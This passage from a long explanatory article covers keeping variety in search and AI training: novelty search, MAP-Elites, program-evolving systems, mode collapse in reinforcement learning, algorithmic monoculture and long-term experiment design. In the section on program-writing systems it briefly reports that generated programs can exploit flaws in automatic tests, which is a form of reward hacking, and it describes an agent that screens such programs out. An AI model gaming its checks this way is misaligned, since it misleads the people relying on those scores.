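Each of these measures also depends on someone's decision about which differences count. In the Spotify experiment, a podcast's creator chose its category labels. Someone who played one podcast with four labels had an entropy of 2 bits, while someone who played three different podcasts about sport had an entropy of zero. Holtz and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the narrowing they found arose because personalised podcasts had fewer labels.

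Pinterest has changed its definition of similarity several times. It first used categories, such as cooking and fashion, and patterns in what people save together, then added the look of an image and the text attached to it. Each definition produces a different feed. A system that compares only appearance would treat two unrelated recipes photographed on white plates as near-duplicates, while ten photographs of the same sofa would count as diverse under categories alone if they came from ten kinds of article. In news, a list can cover politics, sport and business but give one party's view of all three, so a platform worried about division may need bridging-based ranking instead.

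A team can test its definition of variety by showing users pairs of items and asking whether they would want both. If users often want both items in a pair that the system treats as almost identical, the system is removing variety they value. If they see no real difference between items that the system treats as very different, it is giving up relevance for variety they don't notice.

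## Keeping variety in search, in trained models and across organisations

Variety can matter even to someone who wants only one result. An engineer looking for the fastest robot may need to keep some slow ones, because the fastest design might be a modified version of one of them. Similarly, a language model can lose, early in training, a kind of answer that would have been needed later. An industry that relies on a single system has no alternative when that system fails.

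### How a score leads a search into a dead end

Many search methods work by *hill climbing*. They change the current solution slightly, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. This greedy process stops at a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change can improve, even if a much better one exists elsewhere.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The search kept a population of 250 networks, copied the best-scoring ones with random changes, and tested the copies. A network's score depended on how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out.

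Several dead ends in the maze led towards the goal. Suppose one of them stops 2 metres from the goal, while the only open route first takes the robot 8 metres away. A network that steers the robot into the dead end scores higher than one that gets it halfway along the open route, so the search keeps the wrong one. In the harder of two mazes, the search reached the goal in only 3 of 40 runs, with up to 250,000 tests in each run. Choosing networks at random did about as well, reaching it in 4 of 40.

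The score correctly identified success, since only a robot at the goal could get full marks, but it was a poor guide to which failures were worth building on.

### Searching for anything new

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the goal when it chooses which networks to copy:

1. Run each robot and record where it finishes.
2. Find the *k* nearest finishing points of other robots, in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries.
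3. Use the average distance to those points as the robot's novelty score.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Copy the most novel networks with random changes, and repeat until a robot reaches the goal.

If μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of robot *x*, its novelty is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ).

Suppose earlier robots finished 9, 10 and 10 metres along a corridor, and *k* is 2. Another robot that finishes at 10 metres scores 0, while one that finishes at 4 metres scores 5.5. The search copies the robot at 4 metres, even if it is further from the goal.

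Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. In the easier maze, novelty search and the goal-based search both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average and the goal-based search about 56,000. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked further than those produced by a search that rewarded distance.

Novelty search works in a closed maze because robots can finish in only a limited number of places. Once earlier robots have finished in the dead ends, a new one has to go further along the open route to end somewhere different. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could find endless new places to stop outside the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-based search in 2 of 100.

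The result also depends on how the search compares robots. The search still worked when the maze was divided into 16 squares and all robots in a square were treated as the same, but it was about three times slower. Comparing robots only by their distance from the goal cut the success rate to 11 of 40, because a robot in a dead end looked the same as one equally far from the goal on the open route.

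Lehman and Stanley chose mazes that would mislead a goal-based search, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice. A quick way to check for it is to compare a search guided by the score with one that selects at random. If the guided search does no better, the score is probably misleading it.

### Keeping the best solution of each kind

Novelty search pays no attention to quality, so it will keep a robot that falls over in an unusual way. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a method that looks for good solutions of many kinds. Their algorithm, *MAP-Elites*, works as follows:

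1. Choose a performance score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features that should vary, such as height and weight.
2. Divide the range of each feature into bins, which together form a grid of cells.
3. Generate some random solutions and put each one in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best in each cell.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its solution.
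5. Test the copy and find its cell. Keep the copy if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until time runs out.

Suppose the fastest short, heavy robot runs at 5 km/h and the fastest tall, light one at 3 km/h. A new tall, light robot that runs at 4 km/h replaces the 3 km/h one. A search that kept only the fastest robot overall would have discarded both. If a later change to the tall, light robot raises its speed to 7 km/h, it becomes the fastest overall, and the search could not have reached it from the short, heavy one.

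Selection within each cell is still greedy, since only the highest-scoring solution is kept. Variety comes from holding a separate competition in each cell. One measure of progress is the *QD-score* (for "quality-diversity"), which *GAE* (2026) defines as the sum of the scores in all occupied cells. Here it rises from 8 to 9 to 12. It can't fall, because a new solution is kept only if it fills an empty cell or beats the occupant.

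The method needs a small number of measurable features. With ten bins per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. If the speed test is noisy, a robot that once ran unusually fast by luck may keep its cell ahead of better robots, so the stored robots are worth retesting from time to time.

Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often finds a better solution than methods that search only for the single best one. They published this as a preliminary draft and planned to redo all the experiments, so later tests are stronger evidence.

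### Variety in systems that write programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs over many rounds. Mathematicians have since applied it to 67 research problems. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) reports that it matched the best known result in many cases and sometimes improved on it.

AlphaEvolve's developers said they took ideas from MAP-Elites and *island models*, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that they gave no further details. The workings are easier to see in OpenEvolve, an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve. In each round, OpenEvolve gives a language model a stored program, along with some other good programs. The model writes a changed version of the stored program, an automatic test scores it, and OpenEvolve keeps the new version if it scores higher than the program already in its cell.

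Islands are separate populations that evolve side by side and occasionally exchange their best programs. This slows the spread of an early success that might otherwise displace other approaches before they had time to develop. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better ways to rank documents, gives each island its own grid, with programs arranged by code length and by how much their text differs from that of the other programs. Every so often, the top programs on each island move to neighbouring islands, but each program can move only once.

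*CodeEvolve* (2025) tested replacing the MAP-Elites grid with a simpler rule, which keeps a fixed number of programs and admits a new one only if it beats the worst of them. It found that MAP-Elites was necessary to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. A version of MAP-Elites with irregularly shaped cells had the best average score and needed the fewest attempts. Because the simpler rule also kept many programs, the test suggests that it helps to keep different kinds of programs, not just many of them. The test covered only one system, and a simpler search might do better on a different set of problems.

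A grid doesn't protect against a bad metric. A program that exploits a flaw in the automatic test can take over its cell, and modified copies of it can take over other cells. For this reason, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has another AI agent review new programs and reject any that cheat before they enter the database.

### Why training settles on one of several good answers

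Training can reduce variety in a similar way. In *mode collapse*, a trained model concentrates on a few of many equally good answers. Suppose two answers to a question, A and B, are both correct and each earn a reward of 1. If the model gives A with probability *p*(A) and B with probability *p*(B), its expected reward is *p*(A) + *p*(B). A model that gives each answer half the time earns 1, and so does a model that always gives A, so the reward doesn't favour keeping both.

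The model then comes to favour one of them by chance. Suppose it starts by giving A and B 25% of the time each and a wrong answer the other half. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average. In a group of eight, the model might give A three times, B once and a wrong answer four times. The average reward is 0.5, so each correct answer is 0.5 above it. A gets a total push of 1.5 and B gets 0.5. A is now more likely to appear in the next group, where it will probably get the larger push again.

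Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this happens even without sampling noise, once one answer is slightly ahead. In their simplified model of training, the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

d/d*t* log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ,

where *a* is the amount by which an answer beats the average reward. If A has a probability of 0.3, B has 0.2 and both have an advantage of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10, so A's lead grows.

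Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but it can be slow. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and correct answers score barely above the average, so training pushes the model towards A less strongly. A model that quickly becomes accurate could therefore keep producing both answers for a long time.

An answer that has become rare is hard to recover, because training can only reinforce answers that the model gives. In groups of 16 sampled answers, an answer with a 30% probability appears at least once in 99.7% of groups, but an answer with a 1% probability appears in only 15%.

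### What collapse costs

A model's score on a single try can hide a loss of variety. Suppose one model has a 0.5 probability of solving each problem on any try, while another always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 0.5 on one try. With ten independent tries per problem, the first model solves each problem at least once with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999, while the second still scores 0.5.

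The extra tries help only if something, such as a test suite for code, can pick out the correct answer. Without such a check, a user who gets ten conflicting answers may be no better off. The consistent model may even be more useful, because people can learn which problems it solves.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much variety training removes in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (October 2026). Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains five kinds of problem, each with several correct solutions. In one kind, the task is to colour the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. A program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it is, so rewording an answer doesn't count as variety.

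Their main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. If *q* is the share of correct answers that use a given solution, this chance equals 1 − Σ*q*². A model that uses one solution in 90% of its correct answers and another in 10% scores 0.18, while an even split between the two scores 0.5. Accuracy doesn't enter the formula, so a model can't raise its score just by being right more often.

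The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on each kind of problem, using three common methods. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with one of the methods.

The seven large commercial and open models tested already concentrated their answers on very few solutions. On problems with up to 355 known solutions, each model had fewer than 1.5 *effective modes* (the number of equally used solutions that would give the same variety). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, coloured the network correctly in all 1,024 attempts, eight at each of 128 problems, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem.

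More attempts didn't help much. The Python problems had several hundred valid results on average, but about 500 attempts at each problem found only between one and four of them. This doesn't show that training caused the concentration in the large models, because the researchers couldn't test the same models before training.

### Giving rare answers a larger reward

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each answer's reward by that answer's frequency in its group. In the group with three As, one B and four wrong answers, A's frequency is 3/8 and B's is 1/8, so the reward is now 2.67 for each A and 8 for the B. The group average is 2. The three As exceed it by a total of 2 and the single B exceeds it by 6, so training reinforces B more than A and B catches up.

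They tested this on three sets of puzzles with a known, finite list of valid answers, and measured what share of those answers each trained model produced.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible causes | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 32% | 90% |
| Explaining genetic traits | 9.5% | 61% |

The method also helped find possible drug molecules. With 10,000 tests, it found 7,371 different molecules that passed a quality threshold, while a standard method found 5,695. With a stricter threshold, it found 1,580, compared with 418 for the standard method.

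The group has to be large enough to estimate frequencies. On the first set of puzzles, the method found 18% of the valid answers with groups of four and 44% with groups of 16. But it found only 26% with groups of 32 under the same settings, so a team may have to tune it carefully.

A more basic concern is that the method trains the model to give each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose two excellent answers have a reward of 1 each and a hundred mediocre ones have a reward of 0.1 each. The mediocre answers account for 10 of the total reward of 12, so in theory the model would give a mediocre answer 83% of the time. The method suits problems where an answer either passes or fails, or where the designer gives no reward below a threshold.

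### Replaying answers that the model has stopped giving

d'Aliberti and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the examples instead. Their method stores one correct example of each solution the first time the model finds it. During later training, the model practises all the stored solutions equally, so a solution that it found once gets as much practice as one it found a thousand times.

With their best version, a small model solved 90% more problems within eight attempts than with a standard method, and had 1.9 times as many effective modes. The two also differed in their underlying training method, but adding replay alone improved both accuracy and diversity. When the researchers changed a problem afterwards, for example by removing a colour, models trained with replay were more likely to have another answer that still worked.

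Replay can preserve only what the model has already found, while a KL penalty can preserve only the variety the model started with. On average, the KL penalty gave lower accuracy than replay at the same level of diversity. The penalty did better on two kinds of problem where the original model was already varied, so it is worth measuring that variety before choosing a method.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, change the target of training. They point out that standard methods in effect minimise a KL divergence that barely penalises a missing answer. If the ideal is to give answers A and B half the time each, a model that always gives A has a divergence of only 0.69 from that ideal. Measured in the other direction, from the ideal to the model, the divergence is infinite because the model never gives B.

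Computing that second measure over all possible answers would be impractical, so Li and colleagues approximate it within each group. They set a target in which answers with higher rewards get higher probabilities, then penalise the model for differing from it. On hard optimisation problems such as planning routes, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% for problems in text and from 38.4% to 43.1% for those in images. Scores in mathematics rose by 2.0%. The method can't restore an answer that is missing from the whole group.

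### Keeping entropy up during training

If designers cannot list the different solutions to a problem, they can instead monitor the entropy of the model's choices at each token.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, explain why entropy usually falls. Reinforcing a token makes the distribution more uneven if the token was already likely, and more even if it was unlikely. Because a good model's likely choices are often right, training mostly reinforces likely tokens. In their experiments, GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy.

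They propose two ways to control this:

- REPO reduces the reward signal for tokens that were already likely and increases it for unlikely ones. It doubles the strength of this correction when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above.
- ADAPO adjusts a limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. Standard GRPO stops at about 20% in either direction. ADAPO lets the upper limit vary between 20% and 32%, and raises it when entropy is low, so that unlikely tokens can gain ground faster.

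Both methods scored higher than the training methods they modified. The benefit was clearest when the researchers trained a model on one task and then on another. A model that had lost its entropy while training on competition mathematics learned much less when they then trained it to use apps, and the same happened in the reverse order.

A simpler method, however, got the highest score on the app-using test, with 79% on the normal tasks and 71% on the harder ones. It updates the model only once on each batch of fresh answers instead of reusing them. Part of the improvement came from more precise arithmetic. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding numbers to a common 16-bit format made entropy fall faster, so some reported cases of collapse may have been side effects of rounding. A team should check for this effect before adding a new term to the reward.

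### Constant entropy and increasingly similar images

Entropy can also stay the same while variety falls. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, found this in models that generate images by refining random noise step by step. At each step, the model predicts the next version of the image, and the system adds a fixed amount of randomness to it. The step's entropy depends only on that amount, so training can't change it.

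If archers whose hands all shake by the same amount aim at different parts of a target, their arrows land far apart. If a coach teaches them all to aim at one spot, the arrows land close together, even though their hands shake as much as before. Training similarly moved the image model's predictions towards a narrow range of pictures that the reward model scored highly.

Tan and colleagues therefore measured entropy with an image-recognition model, which responds to differences people would notice, such as a person's pose or the layout of a room. They added this measure to the reward. The table shows the score from the reward model used in training and a separate measure of how much the images for one prompt differ.

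| Training | Quality score | Image diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.226 | 0.70 |
| Standard training | 0.243 | 0.54 |
| With a reward for ordinary entropy | 0.240 | 0.53 |
| With a small reward for visible variety | 0.240 | 0.66 |
| With a larger reward for visible variety | 0.235 | 0.78 |

Rewarding ordinary entropy didn't help. The small reward for visible variety recovered most of the lost diversity, and the larger one produced more variety than the original model had, with a better quality score than before training. Designers should therefore measure variety in the outputs people receive, even if the training software already reports entropy.

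### When one reliable answer is better

Many users want only one good answer. Someone who asks for Albert Einstein's birthday has no use for variety, and a company that uses a model to fill in tax forms probably wants the same result every time. d'Aliberti and colleagues also warn that an unusual solution can be risky or costly even if it passes the test.

This objection holds when a question has one correct answer, when consistency is itself useful, or when nobody can check the alternatives. It is weaker for brainstorming, search with an automatic test, and models that developers intend to train further. It also leaves out what happens when many people ask the same question. If a hundred café owners ask for a name and all get the same good suggestion, it may suit each café on its own but won't distinguish it from the others.

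*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that trains one model to behave differently in each of several numbered roles. During training, each of six roles answers the same question, and an answer earns a bonus for being different from the most similar of the other five. It gets the bonus only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers, which stops the model from earning the bonus with nonsense. To get one ordinary answer, a user leaves out the role number.

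When the researchers asked each model for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model named 40 different shades and the original named 18. The trained model's average score on seven tests of general ability also rose by 10.3 percentage points, so in this case it gained variety without losing accuracy.

### Similar answers from different models

Asking several companies' models may add little variety, because different models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. Liwei Jiang and colleagues found this in a 2025 paper, *Artificial Hivemind*. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. *Forty Shades of Blue* explains that the sameness appears both in one model's repeated answers and between models.

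d'Aliberti and colleagues found more variety between models on ModeBench. Different models settled on different solutions, so combining answers from two models covered more solutions than either did alone. The type of question may explain the difference. Models learn from much of the same writing, which is full of comparisons between time and rivers, but it gives them little reason to prefer one valid colouring of a network to another. A team that plans to use several models for variety should therefore test them on its own questions.

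### When every employer uses the same ranking

Organisations can also lose variety by adopting the same system, which is called *algorithmic monoculture*. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can reduce the overall quality of hiring even if the shared system is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose two employers each have one job to fill. One applicant is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. Each employer's interviewers recognise the outstanding applicant 60% of the time, and a ranking algorithm does so 80% of the time. The employers choose one after the other, in random order. The two teams of interviewers make mistakes independently, but if both employers use the algorithm and it misses the applicant for one, it also misses them for the other.

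| Method | Employer 1 hires the applicant | Employer 2 hires the applicant | Either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use interviewers | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Employer 1 uses the algorithm, Employer 2 uses interviewers | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

An employer whose rival uses interviewers improves its chances from 42% to 56% by switching to the algorithm. If the rival already uses the algorithm, switching improves them from 36% to 40%. Both employers therefore switch, and each ends up with a 40% chance instead of the original 42%. Neither can fix this alone, because going back to interviewers would reduce its chances to 36%.

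Applicants face a greater risk. The chance that ten employers all overlook the outstanding applicant is about 1 in 10,000 if their interviewers make independent mistakes, but 1 in 5 if they all use the same algorithm.

The shared algorithm is better overall if it is accurate enough, which in this example means recognising the applicant more than 84% of the time. The comparison also assumes that interviewers make independent mistakes. If they all favour graduates of the same few universities, hiring was already a kind of monoculture, and the algorithm may be an improvement. Checking this would require comparing several employers' decisions about the same applicants, because one employer's accuracy figures can't show whether its mistakes match those of other employers.

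### The 1970 corn blight

US corn suffered a monoculture failure of this kind in 1970. To produce hybrid corn, seed companies had to stop some plants from pollinating themselves, so they paid workers to remove the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. Plants with a trait called Texas cytoplasm produced no fertile pollen, which made this work unnecessary. The trait saved money and seemed to have no serious drawback, so one company after another adopted it, and by 1970 about 85% of US corn had it.

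A new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight was especially damaging to plants with this trait. It spread north from the Gulf coast during the summer and destroyed about 15% of the country's corn crop. Some farms in the South lost nearly everything. Each company's decision had been reasonable judged by yields and labour costs, but neither measure reflected how many other companies had made the same choice.

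Farmers could buy many different hybrids from competing companies, so the crop looked more varied than it was. The same can happen with software. An employer that buys screening tools from three suppliers has little protection if all three tools run on the same model, so it should ask the suppliers what their tools have in common.

The industry recovered within about two years, because breeders still had seed without the Texas trait and workers could remove tassels by hand again. An organisation can keep a similar fallback by handling a small share of its cases with a different system. Running the second system costs money every year, and the benefit may not appear until the main system fails.

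## Testing whether a redesign worked

Keeping a small group on the old system also makes it possible to find out whether a new one is better. A team can plan the test in four steps:

1. Before the test starts, name the outcomes that people care about but the new system doesn't optimise.
2. Set a floor for each outcome, based on the largest loss the team would accept.
3. Run the test long enough for people to change their habits.
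4. Keep some users on the old system after the launch.

Suppose a video service starts ranking by predicted star ratings instead of watch time. Predicted ratings will almost certainly rise, because the system now optimises them. The team learns more by asking viewers whether they regret the time they spent watching, and by counting how many genres they watch and how many creators attract an audience. As in the Twitter audit, the team should record which measures it will use before it sees any results.

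A floor is useful only if the test is large enough to check it. Suppose the team will accept a fall in satisfaction of at most 0.05 standard deviations. With 1,000 users in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.09, so even a test that finds no change can't rule out an unacceptable loss. With 20,000 in each group, the margin is about 0.02. The redesign should pass only if the whole confidence interval is above the floor, and finding no significant fall is not enough to show that.

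### How long to run the test

In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their tests typically last three days to three months. Most of the experts thought an effect rarely changes direction after that. For example, a study of 200 tests at Netflix found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

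The exceptions include changes to how a system judges content quality, which a team might try as a fix for an over-optimised feed.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
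| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Activity was higher after a month | Activity was lower after two years |

A team that decided after three weeks would probably have rejected the first two changes and kept the third. Reversals may also be more common than they appear in company records, because teams usually stop a test that starts very badly and never see whether the results would have recovered.

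The experts estimated that a change to social media ranking takes about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test would measure about 15% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

### Keeping a group on the old system

Small losses can add up across launches. Suppose a company makes 20 changes, and each lowers satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations. Every change passes the 0.05 floor, but together they could lower satisfaction by 0.2. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep a *holdout group*, which gets none of the changes, to measure their combined effect. Netflix's 60-day comparison with an unimproved recommender was similar.

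A holdout group can't show which of the 20 changes caused the harm, so the company still needs to test them separately. Users in the holdout group also miss out on real improvements. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies often reserve long holdouts for their most important changes because of the cost and engineering work.

### How Google measured whether people learn to ignore ads

If a search engine shows more ads, clicks on ads may rise at once and then decline as people learn to ignore them. The decline is hard to see in an ordinary test because seasons and other updates also change how many ads people click on. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the effect of this learning from the effects of those other changes.

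Google compared the groups while both were seeing the same ads. Suppose people click on 30 ads per 1,000 searches under the old system, and on 40 when they first see more ads. After three months, Google returns everyone to the old system. If the people who had seen more ads now click on only 27 per 1,000 searches, while the comparison group still clicks on 30, they have learned to click on ads 10% less often.

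This *post-period* begins only after the test ends, so the researchers added a second comparison that Google can track while the test is running. Each day they picked a new random set of browsers and showed them more ads for that day only. In the example, people using these browsers click on 40 ads per 1,000 searches, while people who have seen more ads for months click on 36. Both groups see the same number of ads that day, so the 10% difference again measures learning.

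In this example, the extra ads still increase clicks from 30 to 36. If they had raised clicks only to 32 at first, the same learned decline would have brought clicks down to 28.8, below the original 30.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) tracked how people's willingness to click on ads shifted under ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. This learning followed a roughly exponential curve towards a new level. It depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, including their relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. Good ads made people more willing to click on later ones.

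In 2011 Google changed the auction that selects and ranks its ads, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business. This is Google's own account, and willingness to click on ads is only a partial measure of how well a search engine serves people. The experimental design is still convincing because it uses random assignment to isolate users' learning, instead of relying on a model of everything else that changed.

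A more recent experiment found a similar conflict between revenue and usefulness. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a test with more than 5 million users in which showing six ads instead of one raised revenue per user by 43% but cut total conversions (completed actions such as installs) by up to 5%. It also explains why a test should assign people, not individual searches, to a fixed number of ads. If the number changes at random from one search to the next, nobody sees six ads every time, so the test can't show how that would change their later behaviour.

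### Predicting long-term results from early ones

Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so they can't wait months for every result. They often use a *surrogate*, an early measure that predicts a later outcome. A *surrogate index* combines several early measures into one prediction. Google, for example, used its long studies to build a model that takes the quality of the ads people see now and predicts how willing they will be to click on ads in the future.

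Those studies usually took about three months each, so there were few to learn from. Hohnhold and colleagues found that simple, interpretable models worked better with so little data. Sigerson and colleagues likewise report that the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself, is often hard to beat. For instance, a team could use the effect on visits in the first week to predict the effect on visits after six months.

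A more elaborate surrogate may rely on correlations that aren't causal. People with more free time save more videos and also return more often, so a model trained on user records may wrongly treat saving videos as a cause of returning. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on such records sometimes got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

Past experiments are a better source because they assign changes to users at random. But one group may still happen to contain more enthusiastic users, which raises both its early and late results and makes the two seem linked even if the change did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two halves at random, then use the early result from one half to predict the late result in the other. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so they don't create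 this false link.

Even a good surrogate can fail once a team optimises it. One of the experts described a company whose past tests show that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. A team could raise day-7 engagement by sending a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to enjoy the service two months later. This is another case of causal Goodhart, with the surrogate as the proxy.

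The prediction can also look more certain than it is, because its confidence interval doesn't account for the chance that the old relationship no longer holds. A team can use a surrogate to screen ideas, then run long tests on some of the changes it launches to see whether the predictions were right. It should check each type of change separately, since a surrogate that works for notifications may be misleading for ranking.

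The long-term outcome needs scrutiny too. Platforms often try to predict how many people will use the service each day in six months. A habit that people regret would also raise that number, so a platform can predict it accurately and still choose a harmful design.

### A sleep-reminder campaign that increased late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign to get users of one of China's largest short-video platforms to log off and go to sleep. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed.

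The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 who had the ordinary feed. About 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use was 2.18% higher. Total use remained about 1% higher for six more weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

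Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign retrained the recommender. The system had previously shown some users little celebrity content, so it had little chance to learn that they liked it. The clinic that stopped sending reminder A after one failure had the same problem. The bonus forced the system to explore, and it learned more about users' tastes from their responses. It then chose more appealing videos, even after the bonus ended.

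Changes in the feeds support this explanation. Over the next eight weeks, the share of the first group's recommendations rose by 3.9% for games and 2.5% for anime, and fell by 2.4% for books. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign tended to gain the most. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

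Other evidence is weaker. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%, which is surprising if the system had mainly learned that people wanted more of it. People who stay up later may watch more games, whatever first kept them awake. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The researchers also can't rule out that the videos strengthened people's attachment to the platform. The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign increased use, but why it did so is less certain.

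The eight weeks after the campaign resemble Google's post-period, except that Google returned both groups to the same ads, so any remaining difference came from users. Here the recommender had learned different things about the two groups, so the difference could come from the users, the system or both. A platform could separate these two causes by hiding the campaign week's data from the recommender for a random half of the users who took part. If late-night use stayed high only in the half whose data was not hidden, the system's learning would be the cause.

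A team that counted only how many people saw a reminder would have called the campaign a success. A one-week test of late-night use would have detected the increase, but not how long it lasted.

### What an ordinary A/B test misses

An ordinary test is reliable only if a change for one user doesn't affect anyone else. On the video platform, all users' behaviour helps to train a shared model, so what the model learned from the campaign may also have affected the comparison group's feeds. That would make the measured effect too small. Luo and colleagues expect this influence to be minor because only 10% of users were in the campaign group. After a full launch, the shared model would learn from everyone's response to the campaign.

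A switchback test like Lyft's can capture effects across a whole market, but it works poorly if a model retains what it learned during the previous period. A company can instead train a separate model for each group, but a model trained on 5% of users has much less data than one trained on all users after a real launch.

Short tests also contain too many heavy users. Someone who opens an app every day is certain to be in a one-week test, while someone who opens it once every 30 days has about a 23% chance. If the redesign mostly helps or harms occasional users, the test will understate its effect.

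Hohnhold and colleagues point out that a test on users can't show how advertisers and publishers will react. It can't show how creators will react either, and the browser-extension experiments have the same limitation. Changing the ranking for a whole language or country would reach most of a creator's audience, but with only a few countries to compare, an election or a holiday in one of them could easily distort the result.

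Scoring outputs one at a time can hide a loss of variety. Judges who score an assistant's café names this way, for example, won't notice if every café gets the same name. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. To catch this, a team has to compare outputs with one another, for example by measuring how often two users with similar requests get the same answer.

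### What the Digital Services Act lets outsiders check

Companies choose what to test and which results to publish, so outsiders may need legal powers to check their claims. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) discusses the duties in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce risks. Article 38 covers feeds that don't use profiling, and Article 40 covers access to data.

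| Article | What the platform must do | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess at least once a year how its design could cause serious harm, including to mental well-being and to children | Which outcomes did the company measure besides engagement? |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Did a test show that the measures reduced harm, and for how long? |
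| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling users | Are people more or less satisfied with that version? |
| 40 | Give data to regulators, and to approved researchers who study these risks | Do the data match the company's summary? |

The European Commission can require a platform to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms, and can fine it for breaking the rules. Independent researchers must apply through a national regulator for access to internal data, and their project must concern risks the law covers. Ordinary users can switch to a feed that doesn't use profiling, but they can't demand the results of an experiment.

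In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding under these rules that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay and its highly personalised recommender. TikTok called the finding "entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission used the same rules against similar features at Meta (Euronews, 2026, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*).

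The European Commission's latest action, on 6 November 2026, concerns TikTok's "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more people interact with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

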